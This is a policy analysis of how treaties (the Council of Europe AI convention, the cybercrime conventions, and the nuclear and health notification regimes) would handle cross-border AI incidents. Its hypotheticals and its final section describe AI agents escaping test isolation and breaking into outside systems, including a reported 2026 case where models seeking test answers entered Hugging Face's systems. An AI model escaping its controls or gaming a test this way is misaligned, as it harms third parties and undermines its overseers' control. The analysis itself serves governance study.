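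According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the convention to cover national security. American officials reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. But EU member states regard national security as their own responsibility, and the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it. The Americans eventually gave way.

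The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaign groups had wanted mandatory assessments at the design stage, but governments resisted because they feared this would harm innovation. The exemption ends when a developer makes the system available. According to the explanatory report, even the system's design and development should then, in principle, comply with the convention.

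This exemption matters especially for frontier AI because some of the most serious risks arise before release. A thief might steal a model's weights while the developer is still testing it, or an agent might escape from a test and attack outside computers. If the escaped agent disabled a hospital, the exception for risky testing would probably apply, but the government might learn of the danger only afterwards. It is also unclear whether a model counts as available for use when only the developer's own staff can use it.

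### What reaches a frontier developer

What the convention requires of a government depends on what the developer is doing and for whom.

| The developer's activity | What the convention requires of the government |
|---|---|
| Training and testing an unreleased model | Nothing specific, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Running a system for a public authority | Apply the main rules |
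| Selling access to private customers | Apply the main rules or take other appropriate measures, depending on its declaration |
| Working to protect national security | Nothing under the convention, though other international law applies |
| Working on national defence | Nothing, because defence is outside the convention |

The convention would impose its strongest duties on a party that had made a declaration like Norway's. That party's government would have to require developers to manage risks and, where appropriate, test models before release. The convention does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. It has no article on protecting model weights. Article 12, on reliability, mentions security but requires parties to take measures only "as appropriate". A model that helps people build weapons threatens the right to life, so the duty to manage risks could arguably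 extend to it, but it is difficult to say what a government would have to do.

The convention has so little detail that very little of it can go out of date. Hoxtell thinks this makes it durable, since the parties can respond to new kinds of AI without amending the text. But the lack of detail also means that a government could follow the convention faithfully and still have no effective rules for its frontier developers.

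### Cooperation between the parties

Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will review how it works, consider amendments and make recommendations on its interpretation. The recommendations will not be binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. The conference has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks. A single party facing an AI emergency therefore could not require a meeting.

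The conference must agree its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force, so the first few parties will have a lot of influence over how it operates. It can restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating the Council's principles. That state would keep its duties under the convention unless it withdrew.

Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public and private uses of AI. These reports will probably focus on laws and programmes. The convention does not require them to cover particular models or incidents, although the conference could ask for such details when it sets the format.

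If two parties disagree about the convention, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can ask the conference for help if both agree. The convention has no jurisdiction clause like the one The Gambia used against Myanmar, so it gives no party a way to take another to the ICJ. Hoxtell suggests that the European Court of Human Rights, which hears human rights cases against the Council of Europe's members, could use the convention to interpret existing rights. That court has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan.

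#### Assistance, warnings and inspections

Article 25 places a general duty on the parties to cooperate in realising the convention's purpose. According to the explanatory report, this means giving each other "the greatest measure of assistance", but the phrase does not appear in the treaty. Even on that generous reading, the article does not specify which office should receive a request, how soon it must reply, what evidence it must supply or when it may refuse.

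The convention does not require parties to notify each other of AI incidents. The nearest equivalent is a duty to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty expressly covers risks that arise in research and in private companies, and the research exemption does not remove it. A government that learned of dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model would therefore have some obligation to consider telling the other parties. But it would largely decide for itself when sharing was appropriate, and it could withhold anything related to protecting its national security.

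Each party to the convention must have its own bodies to oversee compliance at home, and these must be impartial and have adequate powers, expertise and resources. The convention does not give access to foreign or international inspectors, and it gives other parties no right to see the oversight bodies' files.

Suppose the convention were in force between Norway and Ukraine, and an AI agent in a Norwegian data centre disabled Ukrainian hospitals. Ukraine could ask for useful information and raise the matter at the next conference, but Norway would have no deadline to answer. Norway would probably help anyway, because the two governments are on good terms. A party hostile to Ukraine could delay for weeks and still claim to be cooperating as appropriate.

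### Entry into force

The convention enters into force after five signatories have consented to be bound, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU became the first to do so when it ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five signatories but not towards the three member states. The convention still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states.

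A three-month waiting period follows the last necessary ratification, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. If that ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty record of 23 October lists no signature or ratification since then. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members, five are states outside Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 members. None of those 27 has signed separately, so the three ratifications from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

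### Who can join and who can block them

The Council of Europe's 46 member states, the EU and the eleven outside states that helped to negotiate the convention can join without an invitation. The other 137 members of the UN, including China, India and Russia, need one, and the Committee of Ministers cannot issue it until the convention is in force. Hoxtell's description of the convention as "universally open to accession" therefore overstates how open it is to these states.

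Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers must consult the parties and obtain their unanimous consent before it votes on inviting a state to join. The invitation then needs a two-thirds majority and the support of every party with a seat on the Committee. Any party, including one from outside Europe, can therefore block an invitation. If all 46 member states voted, 16 could also block it, even if they had not ratified the convention.

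This is a serious limitation for states without diplomatic relations. Ukraine broke off relations with Russia in 2022, and the Council of Europe expelled Russia the same year. If Ukraine ratified the convention, it could keep Russia out indefinitely. San Marino could do the same to China. Governments may have good reasons for such a veto, particularly in a human rights treaty.

The veto does not apply to states that can join without an invitation. A party that disliked one of these states could not use a reservation to avoid its own duties either, because the convention prohibits all reservations except one for federal states. That reservation lets a federal government limit its obligations where its constitution leaves power to its constituent states, but the convention must still apply to the central government.

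### A modest text in exchange for wide membership

The negotiators knew they were giving up stronger rules. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred broad participation to an ambitious text that few states would accept. They lost little by accepting a weaker convention, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. A treaty limited to general principles was the only kind the Americans could sign without making commitments before Congress had legislated.

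Campaign groups argued that the negotiators had conceded too much. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, warned that the convention could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. The companies' behaviour gives this view some support. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that sent representatives, but Hoxtell found that companies' attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. They had apparently concluded that the treaty would require little of them.

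It is hard to know whether a stronger text would have failed. The United States and Britain might have refused to sign, and without them the convention would have looked like an attempt to extend European law to other countries. The compromise attracted their signatures and those of Canada and Japan, but Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. More than two years after the convention opened for signature, only the European Union, whose own law already went further, has ratified it.

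Legislatures often take years to approve a treaty, so slow ratification does not prove that the convention has failed. Hoxtell compares it with the Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime, which gradually gained members far beyond Europe. The comparison may be too optimistic. Police forces had reason to want the cybercrime treaty because it helped them obtain evidence from abroad. A government that joins the AI convention gets a place at the conference and a general promise of cooperation, which may not be enough to persuade a busy parliament to approve it.

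## Criminal investigations across borders without a bilateral treaty

Hoxtell compares the AI convention to a cybercrime treaty that deals with collecting evidence abroad. Police have no powers in other countries, so they depend on the authorities there to collect it for them.

States have traditionally handled cross-border criminal investigations through bilateral treaties on extradition and mutual legal assistance. Four multilateral conventions contain clauses that serve the same purpose for parties with no such treaty with each other. Two of the four cover cybercrime, and one of those is not yet in force.

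### Clauses that replace a missing treaty

Some governments can extradite a suspect only if a treaty provides for it. Under Article 16(4) of the UN's organised crime convention, such a government "may consider" the convention itself the legal basis for extraditing a suspect to another party with which it has no extradition treaty. The UN Convention against Corruption has the same clause in Article 44(5), the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in Article 24(3), and the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Article 37(5). A Council of Europe table comparing the texts shows that the wording is almost identical.

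The word "may" leaves the choice to the government. Under the three UN conventions, a government that requires a treaty for extradition must announce whether it will use the convention in this way, and if it will not, it should try to conclude extradition treaties with other parties where appropriate. Parties that do not require a treaty must treat the conventions' offences as extraditable among themselves.

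The clauses on evidence are stronger because they apply automatically. If two parties have no treaty on mutual legal assistance, Article 18(7) of the organised crime convention applies the detailed procedure in the rest of that article between them. Article 46(7) of the corruption convention, Article 27(1) of the Budapest Convention and Article 40(7) of the UN cybercrime convention work the same way. Parties that already have a treaty keep using it unless they agree to use the convention's procedure instead.

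| Convention | In force since | Parties | Extradition clause | Evidence clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, organised crime | September 2003 | About 190 | 16(4) | 18(7) |
| UN, corruption | December 2005 | About 190 | 44(5) | 46(7) |
| Budapest, cybercrime | July 2004 | 82 | 24(3) | 27(1) |
| UN, cybercrime | Not in force | 3 ratifications of the 40 needed | 37(5) | 40(7) |

The organised crime and corruption conventions have the most parties but are the least useful for AI. The organised crime convention defines an organised criminal group as at least three people acting together for financial or other material benefit (United Nations, 2000), which excludes lone hackers and accidents. The corruption convention covers bribery, embezzlement and similar offences. The Budapest Convention covers computer crime and electronic evidence of any other criminal offence. The UN cybercrime convention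 is slightly narrower because, beyond its own offences, it covers electronic evidence only of "serious crime", meaning offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Japan and Lebanon have no bilateral treaty on criminal cooperation, but both are parties to the organised crime and corruption conventions. Japan could therefore use the corruption convention to ask Lebanon for bank records in a bribery case. It could not use the Budapest Convention in an ordinary hacking case, because Lebanon has not joined it.

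Even the United States and North Korea are parties to the organised crime convention. In 2018 American prosecutors accused the programmer Park Jin Hyok of conspiring to rob banks, so they arguably had a legal basis under the convention for requesting evidence from Pyongyang. But North Korea's government denied that Park existed. A multilateral treaty can substitute for a bilateral one, but it does little if the other government does not want to help.

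### Who has joined the cybercrime conventions

The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest Convention as of 2 June 2026. Two more states had signed without ratifying, and another thirteen, including Kenya, Malaysia and Mexico, had been invited to join. The parties include the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China, India or Russia.

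A second protocol to the Budapest Convention would speed up emergency assistance and let investigators request some customer data directly from companies abroad. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and in June it had four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Another 48 states had signed it.

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’* reports that Russian officials concluded that one of the convention's articles infringed on Russia's sovereignty. A former secretary of the convention's committee says they misread the article. Russia then campaigned for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

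That treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The three states that have ratified are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The convention will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. China, Russia, North Korea and Britain signed on the first day, and India and Norway followed in September 2026. The United States has not signed. After the Hanoi ceremony, a State Department spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Washington was still reviewing the text.

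If the signatories ratify it, the UN convention will put China, Russia and North Korea under the same procedure as Britain, Germany and Canada. It will still not apply to requests for evidence held by American developers.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an AI agent enters a hospital network in state A. State A's police trace the connection to a model run by a developer in state B, and suspect that somebody used the agent to attack the hospital. They want the developer's logs, which would show whose account started the agent, what instructions it received and which commands it sent. The two states have no treaty on criminal cooperation, but both are parties to the UN cybercrime convention, which in this scenario is in force.

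The rules are in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), which reproduces the treaty's text. (The Council is where EU governments meet, and has no connection with the Council of Europe.)

#### Preserving the logs

A's first problem is that the developer may delete the logs. Article 41 requires every party to have a contact point available at all hours, as does Article 35 of the Budapest Convention. A's contact point can ask B's where the data are and request their urgent preservation. The preservation request must identify the authority making it, the offence, the data and the reason for preserving them, and state that A intends to send a formal request.

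B must act quickly. If A is investigating one of the convention's own offences, such as illegal access to a computer, B cannot refuse on the ground that the conduct is legal in B. Its other grounds for refusal are also limited at this stage. B must have the data preserved for at least 60 days and, once A's formal request arrives, until B decides on that request.

Preservation works only for data that still exists. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the hospital discovers the intrusion after 40, A is too late to have them preserved. The convention does not require developers to keep logs of what their agents do.

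The treaty's definition of electronic data includes programs, so A could ask B to preserve the exact version of the model and its settings as well as the logs. This would be wise, because the developer might otherwise replace the model before anybody could establish why the agent behaved as it did. B may be willing to have the developer keep a copy even if it would never give one to A.

If the developer rents storage in a third country, A might have to send a request to that country as well as to B, because the articles on preserving and searching stored data apply to systems in the requested state's territory. B can still order a company on its territory to produce data that the company controls.

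If patients are in immediate danger, A can ask B's contact point for data to avert an emergency. B has to facilitate this, but its contact point can hand over the data directly only if B's law and practice permit it.

#### Sending the formal request

Each party must designate a central authority to receive requests, usually an office in its justice ministry. The UN Secretary-General keeps a register of these offices, so a state can find the right one even in a country it has never dealt with.

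An exception in Article 40(12) lets B insist on receiving requests through diplomatic channels. This is awkward for states without diplomatic relations, because A may have to send its request through a third country if it has no embassy in B. The UN conventions on organised crime and corruption contain the same exception. The Budapest Convention suits this situation better because its Article 27 requires central authorities to communicate directly.

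A's request must be in a language that B accepts and must describe the investigation, the authority conducting it, the relevant facts, the assistance A wants and its purpose. Where possible, it should also identify the people and accounts concerned. In an AI case, a request for "all logs" would probably be too vague, so A should specify the period, the network addresses involved and the kinds of record, such as the user's instructions and the agent's use of outside software. A can also ask B to take evidence from the developer's engineers, since the logs may be hard to understand without their explanation.

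#### Dual criminality

B can decline to hand over the logs if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. The requirement that the conduct be a crime in both states is called dual criminality. Their laws can name or categorize the crime differently.

The convention makes this easier by requiring every party to criminalise the same basic conduct, but it allows some differences. Azerbaijan has declared that it will punish illegal access only if the intruder breaches security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. If the hospital had left its network unsecured, Azerbaijan could treat the agent's access as lawful and refuse the request.

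B can choose to help even without dual criminality. Under Article 46(9) of the corruption convention, a party must normally still provide assistance that does not involve coercion, such as supplying public records. A similar rule would not necessarily get A the logs, because an unwilling developer would have to be compelled to provide them.

#### Refusal and delay

B can also refuse if it considers that the request is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". This ground could easily apply to a request for a frontier developer's logs, which might reveal how the model works or that B's intelligence services use it. B cannot refuse on the ground of bank secrecy. Before refusing on most grounds, it must discuss with A whether it could help under certain conditions, for instance by providing an edited set of logs. If it still refuses, it must give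 reasons.

The duty to give reasons has some legal force. In 2008 the ICJ found that France had broken a bilateral treaty by not properly explaining why it refused to send Djibouti a case file. But the Court did not order France to hand over the file, and the finding was Djibouti's only remedy.

Parties to the UN cybercrime convention may be unable to take each other to the International Court of Justice. All three states that have ratified the convention have opted out of the clause that allows this.

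B must carry out the request "as soon as possible" and take account of any deadline that A suggests and gives reasons for. The convention itself sets no deadline, and B can postpone its help if handing over the logs would interfere with one of its own investigations.

#### Confidentiality and transfer

A can ask B to keep the request secret so that the suspect does not learn of it. Once A has the logs, it cannot use them in any other investigation or court case without B's consent. But after telling B, A can disclose material that helps an accused person.

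The logs of an AI service are likely to contain personal data, including conversations that have nothing to do with the attack. B does not have to transfer this data if its privacy law forbids it, but B may be able to attach conditions that make the transfer lawful. A must protect the personal data it receives and needs B's permission to pass it to another country, for example if the agent had also attacked a clinic there.

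#### Handing over a suspect

If the logs identify a suspect in B, A can request extradition. Whether the convention can serve in place of a bilateral extradition treaty depends on B's position. Azerbaijan has announced that it will use the convention as a basis for extradition. Vietnam will do so only with states that do the same. Once the convention is in force, those two countries could therefore extradite suspects to each other on the basis of the convention alone.

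If B refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its citizen, it must submit the case to its prosecutors without undue delay if A requests it. The prosecutors can decide not to bring charges, but they must treat the case like a comparable domestic one.

### How long requests take

In 2013, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime published a survey of governments as part of a study of cybercrime. The median response time was about 150 days for a mutual legal assistance request and 120 days for an extradition request. Almost 60 per cent of requests for assistance relied on bilateral treaties, and about 20 per cent on multilateral ones. A limited number of governments supplied these figures, and they were reporting on their own performance, so the real delays may well have been longer.

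A 2014 assessment by the committee of the Budapest Convention's parties was more pessimistic and found that replies normally took between six and 24 months, and that police abandoned many requests and the investigations that depended on them. Most of the states it covered had chosen to cooperate on cybercrime. American response times matter especially for AI because many leading developers are in the United States. A panel appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that American authorities took about ten months on average to fulfil a foreign request.

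These figures are old, and better online systems may have reduced the delays since. But Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, have continued to report slow mutual assistance as one of the main obstacles for investigators. *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), a defence of the UN convention in the Dominican newspaper Diario Libre, still describes the traditional procedure as too slow for data that can disappear with a click.

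If A sends its formal request within the first 60 days, the logs should survive even if B takes ten months to decide. The delay does more harm to A's efforts to stop another attack, because the developer could release a new model with the same fault before A learns what went wrong.

States with closer ties can use much faster procedures. Under a law adopted in 2023, an investigator in one EU country can order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. EU governments accept this partly because they have shared courts and privacy laws, which states without bilateral ties lack.

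### When nobody intended the intrusion

The UN cybercrime convention requires parties to punish illegal access and interference with data and computer systems "when committed intentionally". The corresponding offences in the Budapest Convention have the same condition. If a user tells an agent to break into a hospital, the user has the necessary intent and the agent is the tool. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) argue in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the convention's technologically neutral wording can already cover crimes that involve AI.

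They are probably right about deliberate attacks. But suppose the user had only asked the agent to compare the prices of medical equipment, and it broke into the hospital's purchasing system to find them. Neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in, and criminal law does not treat the agent as a person who can commit a crime.

A could still send its first request, because the convention covers investigations as well as trials, and at the start of an investigation nobody knows whether a person directed the agent. If the logs then showed that nobody did, A would have learned something valuable but lost its ground for requesting further evidence, such as interviews with the engineers who could explain the fault. Several partial solutions to this problem are possible.

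#### Recklessness

A could make it a crime to run an AI agent recklessly, which usually means knowing of a serious risk and unreasonably taking it. The cybercrime conventions set minimum standards, so parties can criminalise more conduct than the treaties require. The UN convention would cover electronic evidence of A's new offence if the maximum sentence were at least four years, and the Budapest Convention would cover such evidence whatever the sentence. But B could refuse to hand over the logs unless its own law also punished such conduct.

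Existing laws on recklessness may be too narrow. Britain's Computer Misuse Act punishes people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know that their act is unauthorised. A user who has no idea that an AI agent has entered a hospital network lacks that knowledge.

Under a recklessness standard, a developer's own safety tests could be the best evidence that it knew its agent might attack other computers. This could give some developers a reason to test less or to keep fewer records of what they found.

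Prosecutors may have another route, but only if somebody dies. Many countries punish negligent killing, and in Germany the maximum sentence is five years, which is long enough to make it a serious crime under the UN convention. In 2020 German prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide after hackers disabled systems at a Düsseldorf hospital and an ambulance had to take a patient elsewhere. They dropped that line of inquiry because they could not show that the delay had caused the patient's death, and an AI case could fail for the same reason.

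#### Corporate liability

The UN convention requires parties to make companies liable for participating in its offences, through criminal, civil or administrative law. A company is liable only if it participated in an offence, and the offences require intent, so corporate liability may not remove the need to find a guilty individual.

The Budapest Convention comes closer to a solution because, under its Article 12, a company can be liable if poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. That person must be human, so the article does not cover poor supervision of an AI agent. States could pass laws that cover it, but their partners might not do the same. Vietnam, for example, has declared that it will prosecute companies only within the scope of its existing criminal code.

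A regulator might prefer to fine the developer for poor security without proving a crime. The cybercrime conventions offer little help because they are designed for criminal cases. Parties to the corruption convention are to consider assisting each other in civil and administrative cases, but only those related to corruption.

#### Voluntary disclosure

Article 40(4) of the UN convention allows B's authorities to send A information about criminal matters without waiting for a request. They may do this if they believe the information could help a criminal inquiry, but they have no duty to.

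The developer could also give the logs to A directly. Under Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, investigators can obtain data stored in another party's territory with the voluntary consent of someone who has lawful authority to disclose it. The UN convention has no equivalent. Voluntary disclosure is likely to be the fastest option by far, and a developer that wanted to limit damage to its reputation might agree within hours. But it could leave out the most embarrassing records, and A would be unlikely to notice.

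National law may also prevent disclosure. China prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. American law restricts when communications providers can give foreign governments the content of their customers' messages. How far those rules apply to AI services is debatable.

#### A new offence

Governments have proposed adding AI offences to the UN cybercrime convention through a protocol. According to Anjum and Abdalla, China wants to punish people who intentionally use AI to spread false information, and Russia's much longer list includes the criminal use of AI. Neither proposal seems to cover an AI agent that breaks the law without anyone telling it to. China's draft comes closest because it would hold some service providers liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services, but this provision still requires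 a criminal user.

Other governments are wary. Britain wants proof that the convention and other international agreements leave a real gap, and New Zealand argues that a new technology is not enough to justify new treaty duties. Unintended intrusions might meet Britain's test, but that would not by itself make criminal law the right response, since A mostly needs to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again.

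### Human rights objections and safeguards

Procedures that help A investigate an attack on a hospital can also help a government pursue its critics. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners object particularly to the UN convention's coverage of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, because each government sets its own sentences. In Thailand, which has signed the convention, insulting the king carries up to fifteen years. Thai prosecutors could ask another party to the convention for a critic's private messages, perhaps including conversations with an AI system.

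The requested state could refuse for lack of dual criminality. It also need not help if it has substantial grounds for believing the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sex. But these safeguards work only if the requested government wants to use them. Two governments that both imprison their critics could easily cooperate, using the procedure the convention provides.

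The convention's defenders point to its other protections. Diario Libre emphasises that investigative powers must have clear limits and independent oversight, and that people must have access to effective remedies. Article 6 also rules out reading the convention as permission to suppress human rights. These are real obligations, but Article 24 leaves each state to provide the safeguards under its own law, so a country with weak courts would apply weak safeguards.

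In the convention text published by the Council of the European Union, a domestic preservation order covers only specified data that already exist and lasts at most 90 days, though a state may allow renewal. Meduza correctly notes that the convention does not make states store everybody's internet traffic, but overstates the requirement by claiming that states must be able to keep intercepted traffic for at least 90 days.

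The UN convention's rules on personal data are much less detailed than those in the Budapest Convention's second protocol. They take up one article of three paragraphs, while the protocol has fifteen paragraphs on matters such as how long police can keep data, how people can correct errors, and when one state can suspend transfers to another. Such detail may make European governments more willing to share data, but it also gives states without strong privacy laws more reason not to join.

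The convention allows a state to limit the crime of illegal access to people with dishonest intentions, as Azerbaijan has done, but does not require it to. A security researcher who accesses an AI company's systems without permission and finds a dangerous flaw could therefore be prosecuted, even if they reported it at once. Article 11 protects authorised security testing only from the separate offence of possessing or supplying hacking tools.

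It is also unclear who will monitor how governments use the convention. In January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on how far non-governmental organisations could take part in meetings of the parties. Another meeting, due in January 2027, will consider whether to negotiate the protocol. Russia has proposed that it include extremism offences and new electronic surveillance powers, and Propp sees the meeting as another opportunity for Russia to pursue its efforts to control information. Democratic governments may find the convention harder to ratify if they expect such additions. If they don't join, the convention would do little to connect states that have no other way to request evidence from each other.

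## Warning and helping other states after an AI incident

A hospital under attack needs to know within hours what is disabling its computers and how to stop it. The cybercrime conventions do not oblige any state to warn others of an attack, and their procedures for help begin with a criminal investigation. Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks are a better model because they require governments to warn others whether or not anyone is at fault, and allow them to do so through an international organisation if they do not deal with each other directly.

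### The nuclear accident conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident almost three days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Exactly five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors civilian nuclear energy, adopted two treaties.

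The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states and entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status list, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. They include every country with an operating nuclear power plant, as well as pairs of states without diplomatic relations, such as Iran and the United States, or Russia and Ukraine.

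#### When a state must give warning

The notification duty covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and similar facilities that release radioactive material or are likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the state where the accident happened makes the first judgment, probably when it has the least information.

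The list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons. Parties may warn of other accidents but do not have to, though the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to warn of accidents involving their weapons.

A state that has a notifiable accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that the accident may physically affect. The text does not limit this to parties, so a neighbour that never joined should get the same warning. The notifying state must then promptly supply the details it has, including the cause and expected course of the accident, the size and form of the release, the weather and any protective measures. It need not wait for all the facts, because the convention provides for updates.

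The IAEA passes each notice to its members and the other parties. It also keeps a list of national contact points, which must be available at all hours. Iran could therefore warn the United States about a damaged reactor without speaking to an American official. If a party without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention, it can ask the IAEA to investigate setting up a radiation monitoring system.

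#### How help works

The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets any party ask any other for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began somewhere else. The other party must answer promptly but can refuse. Parties are supposed to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send and on what terms.

The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory, while the assisting state chooses someone to supervise its staff. Both must protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. The assisting state may provide help for free, and in deciding whether to charge, it must consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries. If it charges, the requesting state must normally pay promptly.

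Under the nuclear assistance convention, visiting experts cannot face arrest or lawsuits in the requesting state for what they do on duty, and that state cannot seize their equipment. Except in cases of wilful misconduct, the requesting state also gives up the right to sue over damage the helpers cause, deals with claims from other people, and compensates the assisting state for injured staff and lost equipment. These rules on claims cover only harm done while helping, so a state whose reactor caused the accident does not escape responsibility for it by sending a team. Parties can opt out of many of these protections, so a government would need to check which ones apply before sending anyone. The IAEA's status list, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, recorded 128 parties in November 2023.

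Similar protections could matter after an AI incident if the developer's engineers had to visit a country where their own has no embassy. If they helped by video call instead, immunity would matter less, but the states would still need rules on confidentiality and costs.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told a 2022 meeting that all the agency's wartime help to Ukraine with nuclear safety had gone through the international framework that includes the two conventions (agency account reposted by the health news forum FluTrackers, 2022). Grossi is not a neutral judge of his own agency, but the IAEA was able to work with both Russia and Ukraine even though they had broken off relations.

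### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations bind almost every state. A government has 48 hours to assess urgent reports of an event. If the event may be an international public health emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, so the two steps together should take about three days. The WHO's director-general later decides, with expert advice, whether the event is an emergency, so the government does not have to.

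A flow chart in Annex 2 helps officials decide what to report. They must always report a case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other events, they answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

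The state must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. Older regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS when it emerged in 2002. The questions can cover diseases that nobody has seen before, and the list prevents officials from arguing over whether to report the worst known ones.

Amendments in force since September 2025 created a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency, and required each state to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also require officials to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with no known cause. The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not bind it.

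The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the deadline.

A government that reports an incident quickly may suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The WHO's International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but did not prevent these bans. If a state disclosed a dangerous fault in one of its AI models, other countries could similarly ban the model.

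### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

A warning can fail to arrive because the rule does not cover the event, because the people responsible do not know about the event, or because they know and keep quiet. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these happened.

In late September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear reactors. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, describe the release as probably the largest ever accidental one from civilian reprocessing, which recovers useful material from spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked 43 states in the region whether they knew of an event that could explain it, and none reported one. ASN, France's nuclear safety authority, noted that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the 1986 convention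 requires the source country to do so.

The evidence points to Mayak, a large Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals. Weather models traced the cloud to that area. Russia's own weather service had measured ruthenium at a nearby village at 986 times the previous month's level, according to the environmental group Bellona. Hopp and colleagues compared air filters from Vienna and found that the one exposed to the cloud contained a mix of stable ruthenium isotopes matching spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel. The match does not prove where the accident happened, since other countries use similar reactors, but few places reprocess the fuel.

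Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. A Russian institute set up an international commission of scientists, but ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that the commission had reached no joint conclusion.

Even if the cloud came from Mayak, it is debatable whether Russia broke the convention. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA judged the radiological significance of the airborne concentrations to be "very low", so Russia could argue that the release never met the threshold. ASN evidently thought the duty applied. AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) supports that view somewhat, reporting that French experts estimated a release of this size in France would have required measures to protect people nearby. The convention also covers accidents that *may* have significant effects abroad, and an operator could not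 have known in the first hours that the cloud would be harmless to other countries.

Detection worked very well across Europe, but it is less clear what happened inside Russia. A Russian inspector who visited Mayak that November reported no anomalies from the month before, which could mean that the operator missed the release, hid it from the regulator, or was not the source. The IAEA could ask questions, but the convention gave it no power to inspect the site.

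### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

#### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models were looking for the answers to their test, and a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

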